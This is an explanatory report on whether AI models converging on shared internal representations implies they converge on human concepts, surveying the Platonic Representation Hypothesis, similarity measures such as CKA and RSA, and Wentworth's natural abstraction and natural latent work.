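# Whether convergence among AI representations implies convergence with human concepts

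## Representations, concepts and the inference from one to the other

Neural networks built by different teams, on different data and for different purposes, often organise their inputs in similar ways. A model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text will both tend to represent an apple as closer to an orange than to a truck. By several measures, these similarities grow as models get larger and more capable. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy disagree about why this happens. They also disagree about whether AI that outperforms people at most things will still sort the world into kinds that people recognise. If it does, such AI will be much easier for people to inspect, correct and instruct.

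The hopeful argument is that AI models are growing alike, so they are approaching something, and that something is how people think. Discover's *AI Systems Are Converging On the Human Perception of Reality* draws this conclusion in its headline. AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, an introduction for newcomers to AI safety, explains that if the hypothesis holds, even a very powerful AI will think in concepts that humans can understand. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the conclusion does not follow. On the view it criticizes, researchers who look inside a model would find concepts they already share with it, and larger models would become more familiar to them.

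Even if AI models converge on the same representations, their similarity to one another doesn't show that those representations are close to human concepts. The inference needs the further premise that human concepts lie at or near the point where the models converge, and people who draw the inference seldom state this premise.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that are often made together: that models of different languages and media share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the shared structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first claim, reject the last and leave the other three open. Even all five together would not supply the premise about people needed to infer convergence with human concepts. The evidence they survey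 does bear on human minds, since it includes brain recordings, but sharing some structure with a brain falls well short of having its concepts.

The premise that human representations lie at the endpoint of this convergence is not trivial either. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the endpoint as what models approach when they gain capacity, data and tasks. People have brains of a fixed size, a particular set of senses and a particular upbringing, so their representations might match the endpoint, fall short of it, or differ from it in some other way. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, illustrate this with a bee, predicting that more brain capacity and more data would not give it human representations.

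### What a representation is

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes internally for an input. The vector for the word "cat" might begin 0.1, −0.4, 0.5 and continue for hundreds or thousands of entries. Each number means little on its own. As Ramidi and Scharp explain, if someone trains the same algorithm twice on the same data from different random starting points, the two vectors for "cat" will point in different directions. But the relations between vectors stay the same, so "cat" is still close to "kitten" and far from "truck".

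Researchers therefore compare similarity structures, meaning which inputs a system treats as close together and which as far apart. Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to each input. They measure the similarity of two inputs by the inner product ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a table, and two systems match when their tables match, even if one was given the word "apple" and the other a picture of an apple.

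Representational agreement is how closely two similarity structures match. Most papers call this "representational alignment", but this report uses "alignment" only for the project of making AI act on human values. Convergence is an increase in representational agreement as models grow larger or more capable. People also have similarity structures, which researchers estimate by, for example, asking them which of three objects is the odd one out or recording their brain activity. Human agreement is the representational agreement between a model and people.

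### Scoring agreement by hand

Two hypothetical models, one of pictures and one of text, represent the same six objects. For each object, we list the two others that each model places nearest to it.

| Object | Nearest two, picture model | Nearest two, text model | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | orange, tennis ball | orange, banana | 1 of 2 |
| orange | tennis ball, apple | apple, banana | 1 of 2 |
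| tennis ball | orange, apple | orange, apple | 2 of 2 |
| banana | spoon, fork | apple, orange | 0 of 2 |
| spoon | fork, banana | fork, banana | 2 of 2 |
| fork | spoon, banana | spoon, banana | 2 of 2 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two systems have in common. It runs from 0 to 1. In this example, the picture model groups items by shape, so it places the banana near the cutlery, while the text model places it near the fruit. For k = 2, the shares for the six items are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 0.67.

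The 0.67 may overstate how closely the models agree, for two reasons. First, there are only five other objects to choose from, so neighbour lists drawn at random would score 0.4 on average. With the ten neighbours among a thousand images that Huh and colleagues used for vision models, chance falls to about 0.01. Researchers calibrate such scores against randomly re-paired data to account for chance. Second, the score ignores distance. The tennis ball may be far from every other object in the text model, but it still has nearest neighbours, and if those are the same fruits in both models, it gets a perfect score.

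Two other measures compare the whole similarity structure. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, lists the distance between every pair of items in each system (fifteen distances for six objects) and correlates the two lists. *Representational geometry* explains that RSA doesn't require matching brain cells to network units, because each distance is measured within one system. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes the two tables of similarities, subtracts the averages, multiplies the tables entry by entry and scales the total so that a perfect match gives 1. Large entries contribute most to that total, so the main directions of variation dominate it. Two models that both put a wide gap between food and cutlery can therefore score well on CKA even if they arrange the foods in almost entirely different ways.

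Two models can pass one test of agreement and fail a stricter one, so whether they appear to converge depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first used CKA and saw only a weak trend. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, reasoning that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measures by strength. Systems that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but systems can agree on all neighbours without agreeing on distances. If distances are stretched unevenly but stay in the same order, each item keeps its neighbours, while CKA can fall.

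### Concepts, grain and carving

For this inference, a concept is a grouping that a system uses to predict, infer or act. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who treats concepts as regions in a similarity space. The distances between items do not determine where the boundaries of these regions lie.

Sets of concepts can differ in grain, which is how fine their distinctions are. One system divides the six objects into food (apple, orange, banana) and everything else, while another divides them into fruit, cutlery and sports equipment. The second system keeps the first's division but also separates the tennis ball from the cutlery. The two differ only in grain, and merging cutlery with sports equipment turns the finer scheme into the coarser one.

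Two schemes can also differ in carving, meaning where their boundaries fall, regardless of grain. Compare the food scheme with one that divides the same objects into round things (apple, orange, tennis ball) and long things (banana, spoon, fork). Both have two groups of three, so their grain is the same, but merging or splitting whole groups cannot turn "food" into "round". A person who knew only one of these schemes would have to learn the other as something new. Finding that AI draws its boundaries in different places than people do would therefore weaken the inference much more than finding that it draws finer distinctions.

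Similar vectors do not by themselves show a shared concept, because two systems can have the same distances between all six objects and still draw category boundaries in different places. In the same way, two people can agree on how alike any two shades are and still disagree about where blue stops and green starts.

Models can also represent a problem similarly and then use that representation differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models working on the same problems, separating the layers before each network reaches a decision from the layers after. The models' similarity, measured by CKA, fell from 0.875 before the decision to 0.274 after it. Some of that fall may occur because late layers prepare the next word and models do not all divide text into the same pieces. But a concept depends partly on how a system uses a grouping, and a high CKA score before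 the decision does not measure that. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind, and suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to consider how systems use their vectors in tasks.

If concepts are clusters, they also depend on the coordinates used to describe things, so two models might cluster alike merely because they happen to have similar coordinates. In the discussion under *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, another LessWrong essay, one commenter notes that colours that cluster tightly when described by their amounts of red, green and blue often scatter when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Another commenter answers that research on natural abstractions relies on information theory, whose quantities do not change when someone relabels or smoothly warps the axes. This answers the point about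 coordinates, but it does not yet show that the groupings that stay the same are the ones people use.

### What convergence can and cannot pass on

Even if these difficulties were resolved and a single number measured agreement perfectly, convergence among AI representations would not imply convergence with human concepts, and school geometry is enough to show why.

If each system's similarity structure is pictured as an arrow, the correlation between two systems is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two models that correlate at 0.9 have arrows about 26 degrees apart, and the arrow for people can be at right angles to both, so that each model correlates at 0 with people. The models could even come to correlate at 1 with each other while still correlating at 0 with people.

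Now suppose somebody has compared one of the models with people. If that model correlates at a with the other model and at b with people, then the correlation c between the other model and people must satisfy

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Castano, Paksoy and Zhang (2014), in *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions*, derive these limits from the requirement that three correlations fit together in one consistent table. In terms of arrows, the angles can at most add up and at least subtract. The consequences vary a good deal with the numbers:

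| Model A with model B | Model A with people | Model B with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | anywhere from −0.44 to 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | at least 0.80 |

The limits apply directly to RSA scores, which are correlations, and to CKA scores, which are also cosines. For neighbour scores, the third score's shortfall from 1 is at most the sum of the other two shortfalls, so two overlaps of 0.95 guarantee a third of at least 0.90.

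Convergence therefore lets researchers extend a finding of human agreement from one model to others, but they must first compare at least one model with people directly. If that model is very close to people, models nearly identical to it must be fairly close too, so researchers need not test every new model from scratch. This inference weakens quickly as the correlations fall. *When is correlation transitive?* shows that two equal correlations guarantee a positive third only when both exceed about 0.71. If the vectors are random apart from the two known correlations, the third correlation will on average be their product, so correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give an average of 0.45. Real systems are not random, and knowing why two of them agree allows a better estimate.

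By the same arithmetic, if two models each correlate at 0.5 with people and have nothing in common beyond that likeness, they should correlate at about 0.25 with each other. A measured correlation of 0.9 would mean that they share much more, and that they are converging largely on something other than human judgment.

In some studies, models agree with one another more than they agree with people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the choices of 18 models with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents. The typical pair of models agreed at 0.093 on the study's scale, while readers agreed with one another at 0.040, and no model agreed with readers detectably more than a reader did. Because readers barely agreed with one another, a model could hardly have matched them closely. Trained observers provide a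 firmer standard. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models rated transcripts of school lessons, and their ratings again tracked one another more closely than they tracked those of human experts.

Vision models supply evidence on the other side. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) ranks such models by how well they match human brain scans and reports that the best matches also resemble one another most. Geometry alone would produce some of that resemblance, because representations close to the same brain data tend to be close to one another. More tellingly, models that are better at recognising images also resemble one another more, and those closer to the best performer tend to be closer to the brain. In vision, at least, good models seem to converge towards human representations.

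### Four views

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues holds that different neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis adds the premise needed to extend this convergence to human concepts: the world has low-dimensional summaries that most learners find, and human concepts are such summaries. Bosch and colleagues and *Convergent abstraction hypothesis* both hold that systems agree to the extent that their data, senses and tasks overlap. A fourth view, for which *Xeno-Interpretability* supplies much of the vocabulary, is that capable systems move past human concepts, possibly converging with one another, to distinctions for which humans have no words.

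The views part on these points:

- how much models agree once chance is taken out, and whether they agree on fine distinctions or only on broad groups;
- whether the agreement comes from the world or from the human-made data that most models learn from;
- whether the structure that models share is the one people use to sort things;
- whether human agreement keeps rising with capability, levels off or falls;
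- what concepts a system uses in fields where it surpasses people, and whether people can learn them;
- whether the agreement is close enough, under pressure, for teaching a system human values.

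## The view that all good models approach one representation of reality

Huh and colleagues started the present debate in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. On this view, a photograph of an event and a sentence describing it are both shadows of the event. A model that learns from enough photographs or sentences does best by representing the world that produced them. Since that world is the same for both, an image model and a text model should end up with the same similarity structure.

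The hypothesis is that good networks come to resemble one another and that what they share is a model of reality. The paper's main experiments address the first part. Its case for the second part rests mostly on a mathematical argument and a small study of colour.

### Earlier work

Researchers had suspected for years that different networks learn similar representations. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching, which joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer, the only part that is trained further. If the hybrid still performs well, the second network can use the first one's representation.

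Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used model stitching to test two scenarios for what training produces. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks have roughly the same ones. The results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. Stitching together networks that differed only in their random starting points added up to 3% error, and stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them added up to 5%. CKA scores for the second kind of pair were much less consistent, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9.

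Stitching may overstate how similar networks are, though. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that some hybrids of small networks performed well even when the joined layers came from very different depths. They suspect that the connecting layer sometimes produces a representation that works but differs from the one the later layers normally receive.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, gave a reason to expect networks to resemble each other, which they call the contravariance principle. Many networks can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object, so any two that can are more likely to be alike.

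### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best score among the 78. They then compared the models' lists of the ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs of places. The lists were much more alike among models that solved many tasks than among those that solved few.

The sample included 49 small networks of a single design that differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Strong models may therefore have resembled one another partly because they were trained on similar photographs.

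The second experiment compared models trained on different types of input. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then again compared lists of ten neighbours. They scored every pairing of layers and kept the highest score. Language models' agreement with the vision models rose almost linearly with their ability to predict web text. Language models that agreed more with a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

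The agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. This is well above chance but still very far from a single representation. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Researchers who later re-tested the trend, including Gröger and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, dispute how far it extends beyond nearest neighbours.

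### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Every task rules out some representations, so a model that must do many things has fewer to choose from.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- **Simplicity.** Networks tend towards simple ways of fitting their data, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

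For the hypothesis to hold, these pressures must leave a single solution, or a group of solutions that are nearly the same. Having many tasks does not guarantee this. Cao and Yamins call their principle a tautology, because adding requirements can only shrink the set of systems that meet them, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. The systems that remain may still be very different from one another.

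A later theorem, from *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024), considerably strengthens the argument from many tasks. It concerns a network that receives noisy observations of a few hidden quantities, such as a fruit's ripeness and sweetness. The network must answer many yes-or-no questions, each of which divides the possible fruits along a straight boundary. An ideal network gives the correct probability for each answer, and the distance of the best estimate from the boundary can be calculated from that probability. If the noise has a standard deviation of one unit, a 50% probability of "yes" means that the best estimate lies on the boundary, and 84% means that it lies one unit away on the "yes" side. With two hidden quantities, the distances from two boundaries that cross are enough to determine the best estimate of both.

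The network must therefore contain an estimate of ripeness and sweetness, whatever its architecture. For common types of output, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers recovers that estimate. The noise is necessary because without it, every probability would be 0 or 1 and the distances would be lost. Vafidis and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including transformers, and found the representations they had predicted.

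They suggest that this helps explain why networks often learn concepts that people can interpret. The explanation applies when the tasks depend on quantities for which people have concepts. If the tasks depended on other quantities, the same theorem would imply that the network must encode those.

The argument from capacity depends on the unsupported assumption that a single best representation exists. Large networks are more likely to reach such a representation, but if several are equally good, a large network can express more of them than a small one can.

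The strongest recent theorem on convergence assumes that networks are minimal, meaning that they have no redundant units. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study pairs of networks that solve a hard task, where a task is harder the more nonlinear units it requires. They prove that if two such minimal networks match at their final layer up to a linear transformation, then, apart from rare exceptions, their individual units match in the earlier layers too. The minimality assumption fits poorly with the argument from capacity, because larger networks have more room for redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal enough. They also show that matching units do not guarantee matching similarity structures, because RSA and CKA scores can fall if one network has extra copies of some units.

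A preference for simplicity could lead networks to the same solution if there is a single simplest one. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, examines whether there is one for world models, treated as machines whose hidden states determine how the world responds to actions. In general, there need not be a single simplest machine. Some simple patterns of behaviour have implementations so different that they do not match even approximately. A unique simplest form does exist for machines whose states are vectors that change linearly, and for machines in which the last state, action and observation together determine the next state. For both of these restricted types, under some conditions, machines that model slightly different worlds have nearly the same simplest form. Whether simplicity leads networks to one solution thus depends partly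 on what kind of machine they implement.

Two networks that compute the same outputs can still have different similarity structures. Suppose that a layer in one network places an apple at (0, 0), an orange at (2, 0) and a tennis ball at (0, 1), so that the tennis ball is the apple's nearest neighbour. A second network could multiply the second coordinate by five in that layer and divide it by five in the next. Its outputs would be the same, but the apple's nearest neighbour in that layer would be the orange.

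Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that almost all of the best solutions for a simplified linear network represent the data differently. Yet the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, selects solutions whose representations match exactly, apart from rotation and scale, even when two networks receive their data in different forms. Training proceeds in finite steps on random samples of the data, which slightly favours solutions with small gradients (the signals that adjust the network). This effect, rather than any of the three proposed pressures, causes the representations to match.

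This agreement is fragile. Huh and colleagues list weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, as one source of simplicity. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, weight decay destroys the agreement between networks that receive the data in different forms, but in a similar linear model, Shi and colleagues find that weight decay produces agreement between networks trained on the same data. Ziyin and Chuang also predict that two networks with identical inputs will disagree if their training targets differ, though they don't report testing this experimentally. Theory therefore supports convergence under particular conditions on tasks, architecture and training, but it does not show that capable models in general can learn only one representation.

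### From co-occurrence to a shared representation

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation might be. They imagine a world of discrete events, some of which tend to occur close together in time. A contrastive learner learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector and scores each pair by the dot product of its two vectors (the inner product described earlier).

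If two events a and b occur with probabilities P(a) and P(b), a random pair contains both with probability P(a)P(b), while a genuine pair contains both with probability P(a, b). The ratio of these two numbers says how strongly the pair suggests a genuine co-occurrence. The best possible learner scores each pair by the logarithm of that ratio, up to a constant c that is the same for every pair:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c.

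The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Suppose two events each have probability 0.1. If they were unrelated, they would co-occur with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they co-occur with probability 0.03, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. Unrelated events have a PMI of 0, and events that co-occur less often than unrelated events would have a negative PMI. Dot products cannot reproduce every table of PMI values, so the derivation also requires the probabilities to be fairly smooth.

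To extend the argument to different media, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one, meaning that each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same image or sentence. Two images then co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences. The PMI values are therefore the same in both media, so an ideal image learner and an ideal text learner arrive at the same table of similarities.

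The argument depends mainly on the one-to-one assumption, which treats images and sentences as two codes for the same list of events, so that both learners receive the same statistics under different labels. Real captions leave things out. Suppose that apples, pears and knives each have probability 0.1, and that apples co-occur with knives with probability 0.03 while pears do so with probability 0.01. From images, the PMI with knives is 1.1 for apples and 0 for pears. If the captions say only "fruit", the two merge into one event with probability 0.2 that co-occurs with knives with probability 0.04. That is twice the probability expected if fruit and knives were independent, so the PMI is about 0.7 for both apples and pears. The text learner loses a distinction that the image learner keeps, and more training on those captions won't restore it.

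Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how an image could express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that where observation loses information, agreement will rise only as far as the inputs' shared information and the models' capacity allow. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. Longer captions produced more agreement with vision models, as this account predicts.

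The derivation also uses the same probabilities for every learner. A model trained on recipes and a model trained on crime novels would see knives mentioned alongside different things, and so would learn different PMI values for them. The shared table of PMI values summarizes one stream of experience, so it describes reality only as well as that stream does.

Different training objectives can produce different representations even from identical experience. Shi and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, that two kinds of contrastive learner approach different similarity structures however much data they receive. In effect, one learns the logarithm of the ratio and the other the ratio itself. For pairs with ratios of 3 and 9, the first learner's values are about 1.1 and 2.2, while the second's are in proportion to 3 and 9. The two learners rank all pairs in the same order and so find the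 same neighbours, but their CKA score stays below 1.

Huh and colleagues (2024) offer pointwise mutual information as only one candidate for what models converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reported that researchers still had no consensus on the answer.

### The colour study

The paper comes closest to human concepts in its study of colour, which builds on *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). In that earlier study, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues took the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples and placed the 18 most common names in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. They then compared those distances with the distances between the same words in language models trained only on text.

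The two structures matched modestly. The best layer of BERT, an early language model, reached a rank correlation of 0.26, which means that BERT and CIELAB agreed on which of two pairs of colours was more alike about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Simple counts of which words occur together reached at most 0.17, and larger versions of BERT tended to do better than smaller ones. The match seemed to come from broad clusters, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink. Within the clusters, Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement on order.

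Huh and colleagues repeated the text study with 20 colour words and extended it to images. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels within four pixels of each other in small photographs and calculated the PMI of the pixels' colours. They arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together, then rotated and scaled the result to fit CIELAB. Text and images both produced roughly the human arrangement. Huh and colleagues show this match in a figure but don't report a score for it.

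The result supports the idea that co-occurrence carries perceptual structure, since nobody told either system how colours look. But both sources depend on human vision. People who see colour wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue because those suit the human eye. The study also compares only the distances between colours, not the boundaries between colour categories.

### What the hypothesis says about people

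Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks resemble human brains and human judgments of visual similarity, and they suggest that brains and networks are alike because they face similar tasks and data. They do not claim that human concepts are the endpoint of convergence. They also apply their reasoning to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They answer that the person could not do so at once but would learn quickly, and they point to studies of children who gained sight after being born blind. This treats human sight and touch as two more views of the same world, but it does not imply that people extract everything those views contain or group things as another learner would.

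"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" further limits its claim to systems that must perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures or only keeps a car in its lane may do better with shortcuts, or with representations detached from reality. According to the paper, robotics has not yet shown the convergence seen in vision and language.

The most important caveat for human concepts is that AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning and performance. Huh and colleagues accept that this could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Present models might then resemble people because their developers chose to keep human-like designs.

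## The view that human concepts are the ones any learner would find

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that for many parts of the physical world, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. He calls such a summary an abstraction, and argued that these parts of the world are the objects and categories people recognise. His view is close to the claim that models converge on human concepts, which Huh and colleagues, writing three years later, do not make.

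*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's research, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore the motion of each hair, because noise soon wipes out any effect a hair could have on the mouse. Most other creatures or machines that had to track the cat could ignore the hairs too, whatever their goals.

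Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

Even if abstractability and convergence hold, people could be an exception and group things in ways that suit their own bodies and history. The inference to shared human concepts therefore also needs human-compatibility as a premise. Wentworth regards this as an empirical claim, so theorems about ideal learners cannot establish it. Slides for a Wentworth talk limit the claim to "most" human concepts.

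### Evidence that human concepts are natural

Wentworth's main argument comes from how people learn words. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he notes that people can work out what someone means by a word from a few examples. This would be impossible if any grouping of things could be a word's meaning. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort a thousand objects into members and non-members of a category. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining ways, so a learner would need all thousand examples. A learner who started with a list of a million plausible groupings could find the right one with about twenty well-chosen examples.

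People must therefore start from a short list, and Wentworth thinks this list comes from the world. But it could also come from people's brains, which are very similar. For this reason, *Natural Abstractions* treats similarity between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

The success of science is better evidence, at least for some concepts. Wentworth argues that short summaries must exist fairly often, or science could not work as it does. Engineers can predict how a gas will push a piston from its temperature, pressure and volume, without tracking molecules. People discovered those quantities, so some human concepts are summaries of this kind.

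The argument is weaker outside the natural sciences. One commenter on Wentworth's post calls the social sciences a notable exception. Another says that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts, which evolution could have shaped differently. A learner without those instincts might form a different concept of justice.

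In an early simulation, Wentworth built a random network of variables and measured what two distant regions, each of 110 variables, had in common. According to a summary in the same discussion, the shared information had only about three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports abstractability, but the simulation could not test human-compatibility because people have no concepts for parts of random networks.

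Human concepts might also be worth learning because people use them. Wentworth agrees with a commenter that an unnatural abstraction can become natural when influential agents use it, because others then need it to predict what will happen. For instance, a machine that forecasts court rulings needs some grasp of what judges consider just. But it could use that concept only to predict judges, and use other concepts to sort its own options.

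### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since tried to define mathematically which summaries different minds would share. Their definition concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

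- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Each half gives information about the other. For example, 350 heads in the first half make about 350 heads likely in the second. But if we already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first half doesn't help us predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation.

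The bias also approximately satisfies redundancy. For this coin, the share of heads in 500 flips has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so either half reveals the bias to within a few percentage points. The exact order of heads and tails in the first half is not part of the natural latent, because nobody could recover it from the second half.

Whether redundancy holds depends on how the flips are divided into parts. It would fail if each flip counted as a separate part, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about rolls of a die and find that grouping many observations into a few large chunks usually gives much better results.

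The temperature of a gas works like the bias of the coin. In a closed container at equilibrium, every chunk with enough molecules in it has the same temperature, so measuring any one chunk reveals it. Collisions scramble the other details, so given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk are nearly independent of those in a chunk some distance away.

The informal essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* extends the idea to everyday categories. It suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. This example fits less closely than the gas, because one chihuahua shows that dogs have four legs and bark, but not how large they can grow. As with the coin, two large groups of dogs would meet the redundancy condition better than two single dogs.

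Many related things have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers, for example, are correlated. Facts about their genes and upbringing may explain the correlation, which would satisfy mediation, but nobody can work out those facts from one brother's height. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts have some feature that always matches and are otherwise independent.

### When one mind can translate another's concepts

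Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to identify when one mind's concepts must be present in another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latent variables. Alice and Bob must divide the observations into the same two parts and assign the same probabilities to every possible observation. Each agent's latent must also satisfy mediation. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else.

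Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's latent Λ_A is natural, she can calculate it from either X₁ or X₂, and the two answers always match. Once Bob's latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers must be independent too. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

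For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

If a human concept is a natural latent, any AI that meets the theorem's assumptions has the information needed to reconstruct it, but the AI may also have concepts that people cannot reconstruct from their own. Suppose, for example, that Alice thinks about a coin's bias, while Bob thinks about its exact shape and weight distribution, which determine the bias. Bob's concept determines Alice's, but not the reverse, because many differently shaped coins have the same bias. Two latents determine each other only if both are natural.

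Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still carry about each other once Bob's latent is known. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either part leaves about Alice's latent. The uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

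In their worked example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The same side usually wins both times, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side won the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

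### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not identify which human words, if any, name natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell leave that to the agents who want to communicate. To show that "tree" names one, someone would have to specify the relevant parts of the world, then show that the concept can be inferred from each part and that it accounts for everything the parts share.

The theorem also does not show that a trained network uses natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that many would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it suits a system that can pass only limited information from its observations to its predictions. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which makes it useful to a system that cannot rely on any single input. These points give reason to expect natural latents, but they do not prove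 that training produces them. The theorem also assumes that the AI and people assign the same probabilities to the observations, which may be false when the AI predicts them better than people do.

Even when one agent's latent is a function of another's, computing that function may be impractical. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a one-way function, which scrambles data without losing information but is practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored the temperature in scrambled form, his latent would still contain Alice's under the theorem. Wentworth accepted this criticism of his earlier results and said he was working on how minds encode abstractions.

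The results also depend on how people divide the world into parts. Relabelling the values within each part doesn't change the information the parts share, but mixing the parts together can. The review describes two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so that either one's position reveals which side the other is on. Physicists could equally describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal which side the centre is on, so this description lacks the redundant information. Wentworth replied that physics gives a reason to describe the world in terms of separate local regions, because nearby things affect each other most. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, since describing particles by their centre of mass is ordinary physics.

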